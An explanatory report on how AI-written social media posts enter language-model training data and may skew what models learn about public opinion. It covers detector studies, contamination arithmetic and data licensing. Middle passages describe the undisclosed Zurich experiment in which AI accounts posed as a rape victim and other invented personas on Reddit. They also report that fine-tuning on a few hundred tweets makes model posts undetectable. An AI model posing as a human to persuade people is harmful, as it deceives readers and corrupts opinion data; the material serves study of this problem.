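# AI-written social media posts in language-model training data, and their effect on how models represent public opinion

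## How language models learn from online posts, and what the worry is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, including social media posts, forum threads and comments under news articles. Language models now write some of those posts, and later models may learn from them as though people had written them.

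When a user asks a chatbot what voters think of a new tax, the answer depends in part on what the model learned from online arguments about taxes. If AI wrote some of those arguments, the model could misjudge how many people hold each view. Two points in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) make this plausible for Twitter and Reddit: AI text is likely to make up a growing share of such sites, often in a form that readers cannot tell from human writing, and developers frequently scrape them for training data.

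A synthetic post is a social media post or comment that a language model wrote entirely or mostly. Many posts are a mix, where a person writes a draft and a model heavily reworks it, or the other way round. These AI-assisted posts are hard to classify because the opinion may be entirely the person's own even if the model wrote almost all of the final text.

### Predicting the next word

CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, uses a nursery rhyme to show how a model learns. The model receives the word "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that could follow. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that "had" gets a higher probability next time. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through the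 text. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can use so much text because the next word serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

The body of text that a model learns from in this way is its training corpus. A small invented case shows how opinions get from the corpus into the model. Suppose a town is arguing about closing its high street to cars, and the corpus holds 1,000 posts that begin "Closing the high street would be". Of these, 600 continue with "good" and 400 with "bad". Let p be the probability that the model gives to "good", and suppose it gives the rest to "bad". Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the average penalty over the 1,000 posts is

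L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

This is smallest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving "good" a probability of 60%, because 60% of the posts call closing the street good. The result doesn't depend on whether closing the street is a good idea.

If 250 synthetic posts are added, all of which continue with "good", the count becomes 850 out of 1,250. The best prediction then moves from 60% to 68%, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind.

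In real training, posts rarely share an opening, so a model has to apply what it learns from one wording to others. Its predictions also depend on everything earlier in the text, so a good model continues a thread on a cycling forum differently from a thread among shopkeepers. No model matches the shares in its corpus exactly, but training always moves it towards what the corpus contains, and many posts on one side make the model more likely to take that side when it continues a text.

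### From the corpus to the chatbot

Developers call this first, large round of training pre-training, and the model it produces a base model. Outsiders know little about the training data of most commercial systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, lists the lack of public information about how developers build their systems among the main gaps in the evidence. One exception is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose makers released the corpus along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% come from web pages collected by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web for anyone to download. Academic documents make up another 13.6% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project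 Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

A base model becomes a chatbot through post-training, the later training that turns it into an assistant with a set manner and set limits. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the example of a prompt in which someone feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. A base model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a document, while a post-trained version of the same model gives the advice a chatbot user would expect.

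In one part of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they don't. Post-training is usually a much smaller job than training the base model. For the largest Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days on the base model and about 9 on post-training. Post-training can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, including which opinions it will voice and how readily it takes a side.

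Researchers have theories about how much of the base model remains in the assistant, but no settled answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, what a model learned about the people in forum threads would remain after post-training, and asking it to describe what those people think might bring it out.

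### Why posts matter for opinion

Training data also contains opinions from newspaper columns, encyclopaedia articles and poll tables, but posts differ in being a very large store of ordinary people arguing in the first person. An encyclopaedia article may report that opponents of a road scheme worry about trade, while a comment thread has a shopkeeper giving her own reasons, a neighbour who thinks she is exaggerating, and often some hint of who each of them is. A poll table might give the balance of opinion more accurately, but only as a few numbers, without people's arguments.

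Language models learn to predict the next word, and information about the writer helps them do it. Marks and colleagues point out that to continue a forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. CSET makes a similar point about product reviews. Whether the reviewer liked the product affects the rest of the review, so inferring the reviewer's verdict helps a model predict the text. The same should hold for a post about immigration or rent control. The writer's stance helps predict the words that follow, so the model learns stances, and which sorts of people tend to hold them, as a by-product.

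Even without AI-written posts in its training data, a model would learn the opinions of people who post, weighted by how much they post, rather than those of the public as a whole. This complicates any claim that AI-written posts distort how models represent public opinion.

### What contamination is, and two things it is not

Contamination is the presence in a training corpus of synthetic text that developers take for human text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setting, in which natural and machine-made data are mixed, nobody can be certain where any single item came from, and each new model adds to the mixture that the next one learns from. The paper represents the degree of contamination as a number between 0 and 1. The contamination rate, c, likewise runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of a corpus, or of the posts on one question, that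 is synthetic.

Those two shares can be very different. If a post is about 50 tokens long, the 250 synthetic posts about the high street total 12,500 tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that is about one token in 470 million, which would round to zero in any audit of the whole corpus. Among posts about the high street, however, the synthetic share, c, is 20%. For opinion, the share among posts on the question matters more, although a corpus-wide figure is usually easier to get.

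Developers now routinely make synthetic data on purpose, too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines synthetic data as language-model output used to train the same model or another one, which includes both unnoticed bot comments and exercises generated deliberately for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents language models' rephrasing of web text as the latest step in the development of pre-training data, prompted by a shortage of usable new text. For example, Olmo 3's developers took posts and comments from academically relevant sections of Reddit, had a small OpenAI model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions, and used 5.9 billion tokens of the result in a later stage of base-model training.

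None of that is contamination, because the developer knows where the text came from and can cap it, test its effect or leave it out. The one unclear case is when a model rewrites a page that already contains synthetic posts. The label on the output then shows which model rewrote the page, but not whether a person held the opinion in the original.

The other source of confusion is that "contamination" has a second meaning. In work on testing AI systems, "data contamination" usually means that a model has trained on the questions later used to evaluate it, which inflates its score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term this way. "Decontamination" then means removing those questions. The Olmo 3 team built a tool that searches training documents for runs of words that also occur in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and they removed more than 60,000 examples for one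 reading benchmark alone. Such a tool doesn't check who wrote the rest of the corpus, so a developer could truthfully call a corpus decontaminated even if it was full of synthetic posts.

AI-written posts can contaminate training data without any bad intent. Researchers call it poisoning when somebody tries to change what a model says by placing text where developers will collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines this practice.

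### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that synthetic posts distort what models learn about public opinion is really a chain of five claims:

1. A material share of posts is synthetic and passes as human.
2. Enough of those posts reach training corpora.
3. The mix of opinions in them differs from the mix among people.
4. Training on them shifts the model.
5. The shift survives post-training and shows in what the model says people think.

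The conclusion depends on all five. If synthetic posts were widespread but developers kept them out of the training data, the models would not be affected. If the posts got in but expressed opinions in the same proportions as people's posts do, the balance of opinion in the data would not change.

The high street example can be written in a general form. Let h be the share of human posts that favour a proposal and s the share of synthetic posts that do. The share in the mixed corpus is (1 − c)h + cs, so contamination moves it by

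c(s − h).

When c is 0.2, s is 1 and h is 0.6, c × (s − h) is 0.08, which is the eight points by which the prediction moved. Premises 1 and 2 together determine c, and premise 3 concerns s − h. Because the shift depends on the product of c and s − h, no share of synthetic posts is "material" by itself. If 2% of posts are synthetic and all of them take one side, they move the balance more than if 30% are synthetic but split the same way as human posts.

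The last two premises determine how much of the shift reaches the finished chatbot. If the base model absorbed half of the eight-point shift and post-training preserved half of that, two points would remain. This calculation is only illustrative, because neither step may work like a simple fraction. Post-training could remove the shift or reverse it, and repeated rounds of training on model output could increase it.

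Each premise can hold to a degree, and each has a weakness. The first combines two claims, that many posts are synthetic and that they are hard to detect. The second claim matters because synthetic text that software or readers could spot would be easy to remove. *When Detection Fails* (2025) starts from the view that people can no longer reliably tell model-written text from human text, which supports the second claim but not the first. The third premise can hold even when the overall balance of opinion looks right. Suppose 3% of people hold an unusual view and synthetic posts never express it. If 20% of the corpus is synthetic, the view's share falls to 2.4%, however the more common views are balanced. Loss of this kind over repeated training is the core of model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated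 data*.

The fourth premise looks the safest, given how next-word prediction works, but it could fail in cases like the high street one. A few hundred posts among trillions of tokens may barely affect the model, which may then rely on what it has learned about similar disputes elsewhere. The fifth premise could fail for a different reason. When asked what the public thinks, a chatbot might use published poll results from its training data or a web search, and the balance of posts would then matter much less. The risk is greater for questions that no pollster has asked.

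Whether synthetic posts distort a model's picture of public opinion depends on whether that picture is compared with what people post or with what the public thinks. Suppose 60% of human posts favour closing the high street, but only 50% of the town does, because supporters post more. If synthetic posts, 30% of them in favour, then make up 20% of the corpus, the overall share in favour drops to 54%. The model now represents the town's opinion more accurately, even though it represents human posts less accurately. That improvement would be luck and shouldn't be relied on, but it means that a shift in the model does not by itself show that it represents the public worse.

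## How many posts are written by AI

Published estimates of the share of social media posts written by AI range from about 2% to more than 80%. Part of that spread is real, because people use AI far more on LinkedIn than on Reddit. The rest comes from differences in how the studies chose posts, which detection software they used, and how they defined AI writing.

### What counts as a synthetic post

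Whether a post is synthetic depends on how its text was produced, not on whether the account is automated. An automated account is one where software publishes posts without a person sending each one. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a thread has published a synthetic post from an ordinary account. A bot that posts the local river level every hour from a fixed template is automated, but it uses no language model.

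Translated posts are hard to classify. If someone writes a post about pensions in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English, detection software may well flag it, because the model chose every English word. But the opinion and the reasons for it came from the person, so "AI-assisted" is a better label than "AI-written", and the post is nearly as good evidence of what people think as one the person wrote in English.

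How a polished draft is classified depends on how much the model changed. If the model only fixed the spelling, the post is still human, and if it rewrote most of the sentences, the post is AI-assisted. If the person types "write something against rent control" and publishes whatever comes back, the post is synthetic, even if that person opposes rent control. In that case, the post states the person's real opinion but gives the model's reasons for it.

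A bot that copies human posts and republishes them produces no synthetic text. It can still make an opinion look more common than it is, since fifty copies of one shopkeeper's complaint look like complaints from fifty shopkeepers, while the contamination rate c stays at zero. An AI detector would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly label every copy as human.

An AI account with an invented life story does more damage to opinion data. One well-documented example comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts, without disclosing it, from November 2024 to March 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team posted 1,783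 comments, which earned 137 deltas, the symbol that users award to a reply that has changed their view. In a statement, the researchers gave the same number of deltas and also reported more than 20,000 upvotes.

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said that AI wrote every comment but that they checked each one for harmful content, so the accounts were not fully automated. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions. In one, the comments came from a model further trained on human replies that had already succeeded in the forum.

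Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the experiment, 404 Media reported. The experiment shows that such accounts can take part in a closely moderated forum for months, but not how common they are. A model that learns from the invented Black opponent of Black Lives Matter gets an extra post supporting that view and false evidence about who holds it.

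### What the detector companies found

The largest measurements of recent posts come from Pangram and GPTZero, which sell AI detectors. Each offers a browser extension that labels posts as the user scrolls, and each has published figures based on the posts its users saw.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Pangram collected 1,002,627 posts from users who had agreed to share their scans. It counted each post once and left out posts under 50 words because they give its software too little to analyze. It classed 13.8% of the posts as AI-generated. LinkedIn supplied about a third of all the posts and 62% of those classed as AI-generated.

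GPTZero's newer figures come from *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), which draws on 43 million distinct posts that users of the company's extension scanned between February and October 2026. From July to October, the software flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI and another 3% as mixed. The table compares these results with Pangram's figures for April to June 2026, which count only fully AI-generated posts. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* breaks down Pangram's figures by post length.

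| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, posts scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

News reports give different figures for AI writing on X because the figures cover different kinds of posts. Pangram flagged 10.0% of all the X posts it scanned and 29% of those over 250 words. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* rounds the second figure up to "roughly a third". The often-repeated "nearly half" applies only to X's separate format for long articles. Pangram classed 23.9% of these articles as fully AI-generated and 22.9% as a mix of AI and human writing, for a total of 46.8%, more than four times its figure for all posts.

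Pangram's published totals don't quite add up. If LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts and at least 30% of those were AI-generated, then AI-generated LinkedIn posts make up at least 10% of the whole sample. If they are also 62% of all flagged posts, the overall rate must be at least 16%, rather than 13.8%. Loose rounding of "a third" may explain the gap, which is too small to change the overall conclusion.

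The overall rates, 13.8% and 18%, are the least useful of these figures because they depend on which platforms the extension covers and how much time its users spend on each. They would fall if the same people read more Reddit and less LinkedIn. The companies' estimates for individual platforms are fairly close, at about 10% and 13% for X, and 4.4% and about 5% for Reddit.

People who install an AI detector are not typical readers. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company's data is probably a "lower bound", because these people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the data could also overstate the amount of AI text if people install a detector because their feeds are already full of it. Both companies also benefit commercially if the problem looks large.

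*LinkedIn AI Content Study*, from a third detector company, Originality.ai, classed 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as likely AI. The study selected posts on nine topics that were at least 100 words long. Its figure is about twice what Pangram and GPTZero report for LinkedIn, but without a common set of posts, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the sample and how much from the detector. A study hosted at Rutgers University is collecting X and LinkedIn feeds from volunteers, according to the Chrome Web Store listing for *Social AI Feed Detector*. No detector company recruited the volunteers, although the study uses Pangram's software to score the posts.

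### Reddit, and the earlier trend

For *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit and trained a detector on the output of 12 language models. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share of posts that the detector attributed to AI rose from 1.77% to 37.03% on Medium and from 2.06% to 38.95% on Quora. On Reddit it rose only from 1.31% to 2.45%.

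Pangram's 2026 figures for Medium, 28% and 31%, are lower than the 37% for 2024. The figures come from different detectors and samples, so they can't establish a decline, but they give no sign that AI writing on Medium kept growing at its earlier pace. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes a similar levelling off elsewhere, citing the marketing agency Graphite's count that the AI-generated share of online news articles, blog posts and listicles has stayed near 50% for more than a year.

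Reddit matters most for public opinion, because so much of it is ordinary people arguing, and every study finds that AI writes a low share of it. In Pangram's data, AI wrote 11.6% of the posts that open a Reddit thread, but humans wrote 98.1% of the replies, which made up 72% of what Pangram scanned on the site. Much of the disagreement in a thread happens in the replies, so a model would learn from them who objects to what.

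In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) measured AI text in 51 large Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024 and grouped the forums by purpose. Discussion forums such as r/politics had consistently low levels. The monthly share of AI comments peaked at 1.28% in r/politics (September 2023), compared with 6.33% in r/askscience and 8.46% in r/teenagers. The researchers suggest that people who come to a forum to express their own views have little reason to have a model write for them. The low levels are encouraging for opinion data, but this explanation applies to sincere users and not to someone running a campaign.

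These estimates are deliberately cautious. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if their software gave it a probability of at least 99%. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left about 9 million of 38 million comments. The data ends in 2024.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether AI comments had accumulated faster in forums where people ask for information than in comparable forums where they don't. It found that they had not, with an estimated relative fall of 5.7% across 223,775 comments from 149 communities. This comparison can't rule out a similar increase in both kinds of forum. The study also found that Fast-DetectGPT, the free detection tool La Cava and colleagues had used, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's writing in comments. Low figures from this tool may therefore be partly due to AI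 comments it missed.

### How far to trust a flag

All of these numbers are shares of flagged posts, and a detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some synthetic posts and it flags some human ones. Suppose 5% of posts are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. In a sample of 10,000 posts:

- 500 are synthetic, and the detector flags 450 of them.
- 9,500 are human, and the detector flags 95 of them.

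People wrote 95 of the 545 flagged posts, or about 17%, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human posts. This happens because human posts far outnumber synthetic ones. If only 1% of posts were synthetic, the same detector would flag 90 synthetic posts and 99 human ones, so just over half of its flags would be wrong.

The overall share holds up better than the individual flags. In the first example the detector flags 5.45% of posts when the truth is 5%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. More generally, if t is the proportion of synthetic posts that the detector catches and f the proportion of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is

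q = ct + (1 − c)f,

and the true share is

c = (q − f)/(t − f).

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly everything that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged in January of that year was probably written by humans. If we use the January 2022 rate as the false-positive rate f, and assume that the detector catches 90% of synthetic posts, then the 2.45% of Reddit posts flagged in October 2024 implies a true share of about 1.3%, and more than half of the flagged posts were human. For Medium, the same assumptions raise the share from 37% to 40%, and only about 3% of the flagged posts were human. False positives matter most on Reddit, which is also the platform where people argue most.

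Old text provides a similar check on Pangram's software. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a free version of Pangram's detector on 490,000 English-language web pages from January 2021 to July 2026. It flagged between 1.04% and 1.09% of .com pages in each half-year before ChatGPT's release. Pew considers most of these false positives, because Pangram's commercial model flagged a much lower share of pages from the same period. The two models agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages both scored, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds because most pages are plainly human-written and any two reasonable detectors would agree on those.

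Pangram reports a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 for its commercial model. If that holds for social media posts, nearly all of its Reddit flags are correct. But if the rate on Reddit replies were 1%, people would have written about half of the 1.9% of replies that it did not class as human.

An independent audit supports the company's general claim but is too small to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages and found that Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium-length and long texts. Even if all 1,992 passages had been human-written and Pangram had flagged none, the usual statistical bound would allow a false-positive rate of up to 3/1,992, or about one in 660. The passages came from news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and none were social media posts.

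### Short posts and models that imitate people

Detectors are least reliable on short texts because each word provides very little evidence. People and models both write "the" and "I think", so detectors can only tell them apart by combining evidence from many slightly unusual choices. Fast-DetectGPT, for instance, compares the probability a language model assigns to the words of a text with the probability it assigns to slightly altered versions.

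A simplified calculation shows how quickly the evidence runs out. Suppose a detector gives each token a score, and the average score for AI text is higher than for human text by a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. If the tokens were independent, then over n tokens the gap between the two averages, measured against their random variation, would be

0.2 × √n.

For a 400-token essay, the averages for human and AI text are 4 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies about 2% of each kind of text. For a 25-token comment, the averages are 1 standard deviation apart, and a halfway cut-off misclassifies about 31%. Real tokens are not independent and real detectors are more sophisticated than this, but short texts are still harder for them to classify.

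Short texts are harder for AI detectors to classify, and the detection companies' own limits reflect this. GPTZero claims a false positive rate below one in 50,000, but only for essay-length texts. Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts under 50 words, while Pangram's performance largely held up. Pangram's social media figures exclude texts that short, and La Cava and colleagues set an even higher minimum, so researchers know least about the shortest posts.

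This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that longer posts are more often AI-written. GPTZero's software, for example, flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters. Much of the difference is probably real, because few people bother to generate a one-line reply and models tend to be wordy. But a detector that misses a larger share of short AI-written posts than of long ones would produce the same pattern.

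Fine-tuning a model on human posts is a bigger obstacle to detecting its posts than their short length is. Detectors rely on differences between a model's writing and human writing, and this training reduces those differences. *When Detection Fails* tested this with X-style posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. The researchers fine-tuned four models on as few as 800 human tweets, which took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26 per model.

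Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were easy to identify because they were longer than human ones and had many more emojis. After fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets, those differences almost disappeared. GPTZero's accuracy in telling the model's tweets from human ones fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Even a detector that the researchers had trained on the model's own output fell from 99.9% to 71.6%. Investigators outside the laboratory could not expect to have such output to train on, because whoever runs a covert campaign will keep their model private.

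Even when GPT-4o paraphrased existing human tweets without any fine-tuning, GPTZero's accuracy was only 68.7%. AI-assisted posts may therefore be harder to detect than fully synthetic ones, even when nobody is trying to hide the use of AI. These results come from 2024 models and the version of GPTZero sold at the time. The company has since released a new version. Better detectors may have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but imitation has also become easier as models have improved.

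Human readers do no better. In the same study, 250 people recruited online correctly identified the source of a tweet 61% of the time for ordinary GPT-4o and 54% for the fine-tuned version. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit conversation next to an AI-written one on the same topic. Participants mistook the AI-written one for the human one 39% of the time, although the models had only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. Participants also had a real conversation to compare with the fake, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

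So the first premise seems right that AI-written posts can pass as human, provided the poster makes a modest effort. The platform figures are therefore likely to miss a larger share of posts from people who set out to deceive than from people who use a chatbot openly or carelessly.

### What people see and what is stored

The browser-extension figures describe posts that appeared in people's feeds. Developers train models on stored text, most of which few people are reading at any given time, so the AI share of an archive can differ greatly from the AI share of feeds.

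Archives contain a smaller share of AI-written posts than feeds do, mainly because archives go back many years while feeds show mostly new posts. Suppose a forum's members have written the same amount each year for 15 years. If 5% of the text from the last three years is synthetic and none of the rest is, the share in the whole archive is only 1%. Pew found this kind of dilution on the web at large. It randomly sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive that supplies much of the text for models such as Olmo 3. In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of all pages, but in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release.

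The 35% figure is somewhat uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random sample. Dolezal and colleagues found the same percentage for newly published websites using a different method, which gives it some support. Pew also counted every page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), so its figures include AI-assisted text. None of these figures measures social media posts directly. Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages, so it probably under-represents sites that require a login. LinkedIn and Facebook, where GPTZero found the most AI writing, require a login for much of their content.

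The closest measurement for stored posts is La Cava and colleagues' study, which started from complete archives of its 51 forums rather than from users' feeds. Such archives can also include posts that have since been removed from the live site. Hundreds of the Zurich experiment's comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the experiment came to light, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. Any copy of the forum made before then would still contain those comments, without a label identifying them as AI-written.

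Synthetic posts tend to be longer than human ones, which counteracts the effect of age by raising their share of the tokens a model learns from. If 5% of posts are synthetic and they average 150 tokens, compared with 50 for human posts, they make up nearly 14% of the text.

Older posts dilute AI-written ones more on some subjects than on others. People have argued about abortion online for decades, so training data includes many human-written posts about it from before 2022. But all the posts about a tax that a government proposed last spring are recent, so the share written by AI will be close to the current share on the platforms where people discussed it.

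## How posts get into training data

An AI-written post can distort what a model learns about public opinion only if a developer collects it and keeps it in the training data. Developers crawl the open web, pay platforms for access, or use posts from platforms they own. These methods reach different sites, and AI writes far more of the posts on some sites than on others.

### Open web crawls

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. A forum page usually holds a whole thread, so a single copy includes the opening post and the replies. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's developers built their web data from 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2024.

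Crawlers can still copy many small forums, blogs and comment sections, but much less of Reddit than before. Reddit blocked most automated crawlers in the summer of 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). A year later, Reddit also restricted the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to stop AI companies from taking posts from the archive. Reddit now plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep out AI scrapers, according to Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026).

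Blocks of this kind may not stop every scraper. Reddit is suing SerpApi, which it accuses of scraping posts to sell to the AI search company Perplexity as training data. A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. If the accusation is true, posts can reach a developer through middlemen even when the developer's own crawler never visits the site.

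Reddit's block on crawlers may also have made fresh web crawls worse as a record of opinion. Reddit has one of the lowest measured shares of AI writing of any large platform, so the block keeps many more human comments than synthetic ones out of the data. A crawl from 2026 probably contains few new Reddit threads but still includes the rest of the open web, where Pew's detector flagged 35% of the dated pages from after ChatGPT's release. The effect on crawls is an inference from the platform figures, and comparing crawls from before and after the block would test it.

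### Paid access to Reddit

Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for access to posts that most crawlers can no longer collect. Google signed its agreement in early 2024 and gets posts through Reddit's data API, which lets other companies' software request them directly. In an announcement quoted by 9to5Mac, Reddit said this would cover new public posts and comments as well as the existing archive, and that Google could use them to train models and to display Reddit content in its products. OpenAI made a similar agreement that May. CJR puts Google's payments at $60 million a year and OpenAI's at an estimated $70 million.

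Reddit's filings give totals but no price for each customer. Before its stock market listing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts signed in January 2024 and worth $203.0 million over two to three years. Its annual report for 2025 (Reddit, 2026) lists "other revenue" of $15.2 million for 2023, $114.7 million for 2024 and $140.0 million for 2025. That category includes data licensing, according to The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*. It made up about 6% of revenue in 2025, and nearly all the rest came from advertising. Other revenue reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% on the year before, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

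Most of the existing contracts will soon run out. At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million in revenue still to come from long-term contracts, mainly for content licensing, and it expected to record all but $24.8 million of that in 2026. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports in July that Reddit would not extend Google's right to train on its posts. Reddit then reported quarterly results without announcing a new licensing deal, and its shares fell 21% in a day. Its chief operating officer said talks with partners were continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

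A live feed can also collect a fake account's comments before moderators delete them, whereas a crawler that visits a month later will not find them.

Reddit has also sued Anthropic, which makes Claude and has no licence. The suit, filed in June 2025, alleges that Anthropic's bots visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said they had stopped. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and returned the case to a state court in San Francisco. The five claims, including breach of contract and trespass, therefore fall under California law.

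The judge has decided where the case will be heard, but not whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges. Whether contract or copyright law applies could affect future training data. AI companies have argued fair use in copyright cases over books, but fair use is not a defence to breach of contract. If Reddit won its contract claim, developers might need a licence to train on new threads even when anyone can read them.

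### Platforms that train on their own users' posts

A platform's owner can get its posts without a crawler or a licence, including those that other companies can't see without logging in. On its transparency page, Meta lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the data it uses to train AI, and it adds new data continuously. It says its data cleaning may include removing duplicates and "low-quality content", but it lists no check for whether AI wrote a post.

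Meta acknowledged in 2024 that it had trained on every public post made since 2007 by users outside the EU (Brice, 2024, *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data*). Most of those posts predate ChatGPT. Brice also reports that X began using posts for AI training in July 2024 and that its settings allow it to share them with xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. Users can opt out. LinkedIn turned on AI training by default in 2024 for users outside the EU and the UK. In 2025 it extended this to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, with an opt-out (Naidu, 2026, *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*).

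Of the platforms, LinkedIn comes closest to training models on their own output. Brice explains that one purpose of the training is to build tools that help users write their posts. Users publish what those tools produce, and LinkedIn can then train the next version on it. Detectors find more AI writing on LinkedIn than on other large platforms. The posts could also train chatbots that people ask about public opinion, not only drafting tools, because LinkedIn's setting covers models trained by its "affiliates", and Microsoft owns LinkedIn.

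Platform owners could in principle filter out AI-written posts better than anyone else, because they can see how an account behaves as well as what it posts. That would help them catch automated accounts, but it would do little to catch chatbot answers that real people paste in.

### What developers disclose

The best-known estimate of how much training data comes from posts is weak. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that Reddit had been "about a third" of OpenAI's training set, according to PPC Land. He was citing what he called OpenAI's last public research paper, which he dated to the era of GPT-2 or GPT-3. When asked about current chatbots, he said developers "don't tell us". Huffman also benefits from a high figure, because Reddit sells this data and is suing companies that he says took it without paying.

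OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) show that it used Reddit mainly to find good web pages. For GPT-2, it collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, so the text came mostly from other sites. For GPT-3, it gave an expanded version of that collection a weight of 22% in training. The papers therefore don't support the claim by Reddit's CEO, Huffman, that LLMs "would not exist" without Reddit data, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data*. According to the same article, he also called Reddit "one of the single largest sources". Reddit posts may well be a large source for today's models, but these older papers can't show that.

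Meta discloses the kinds of data it uses and says its models generally train on trillions of tokens, but it doesn't say what share comes from posts. Outsiders have to rely on open projects such as Olmo 3 to see what happens to a post after collection.

### One comment's path through an open pipeline

In the spring of 2024, before Reddit blocked most crawlers, someone could have asked a chatbot for an argument against closing the high street to cars and pasted the answer into a Reddit thread. Reddit allows this. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told a podcast that such users, rather than bots, are the most common source of "AI slop" on the site, and that the company leaves it to other users to vote the posts down. Checking that each account belongs to a human would not catch these posts, because humans submit them.

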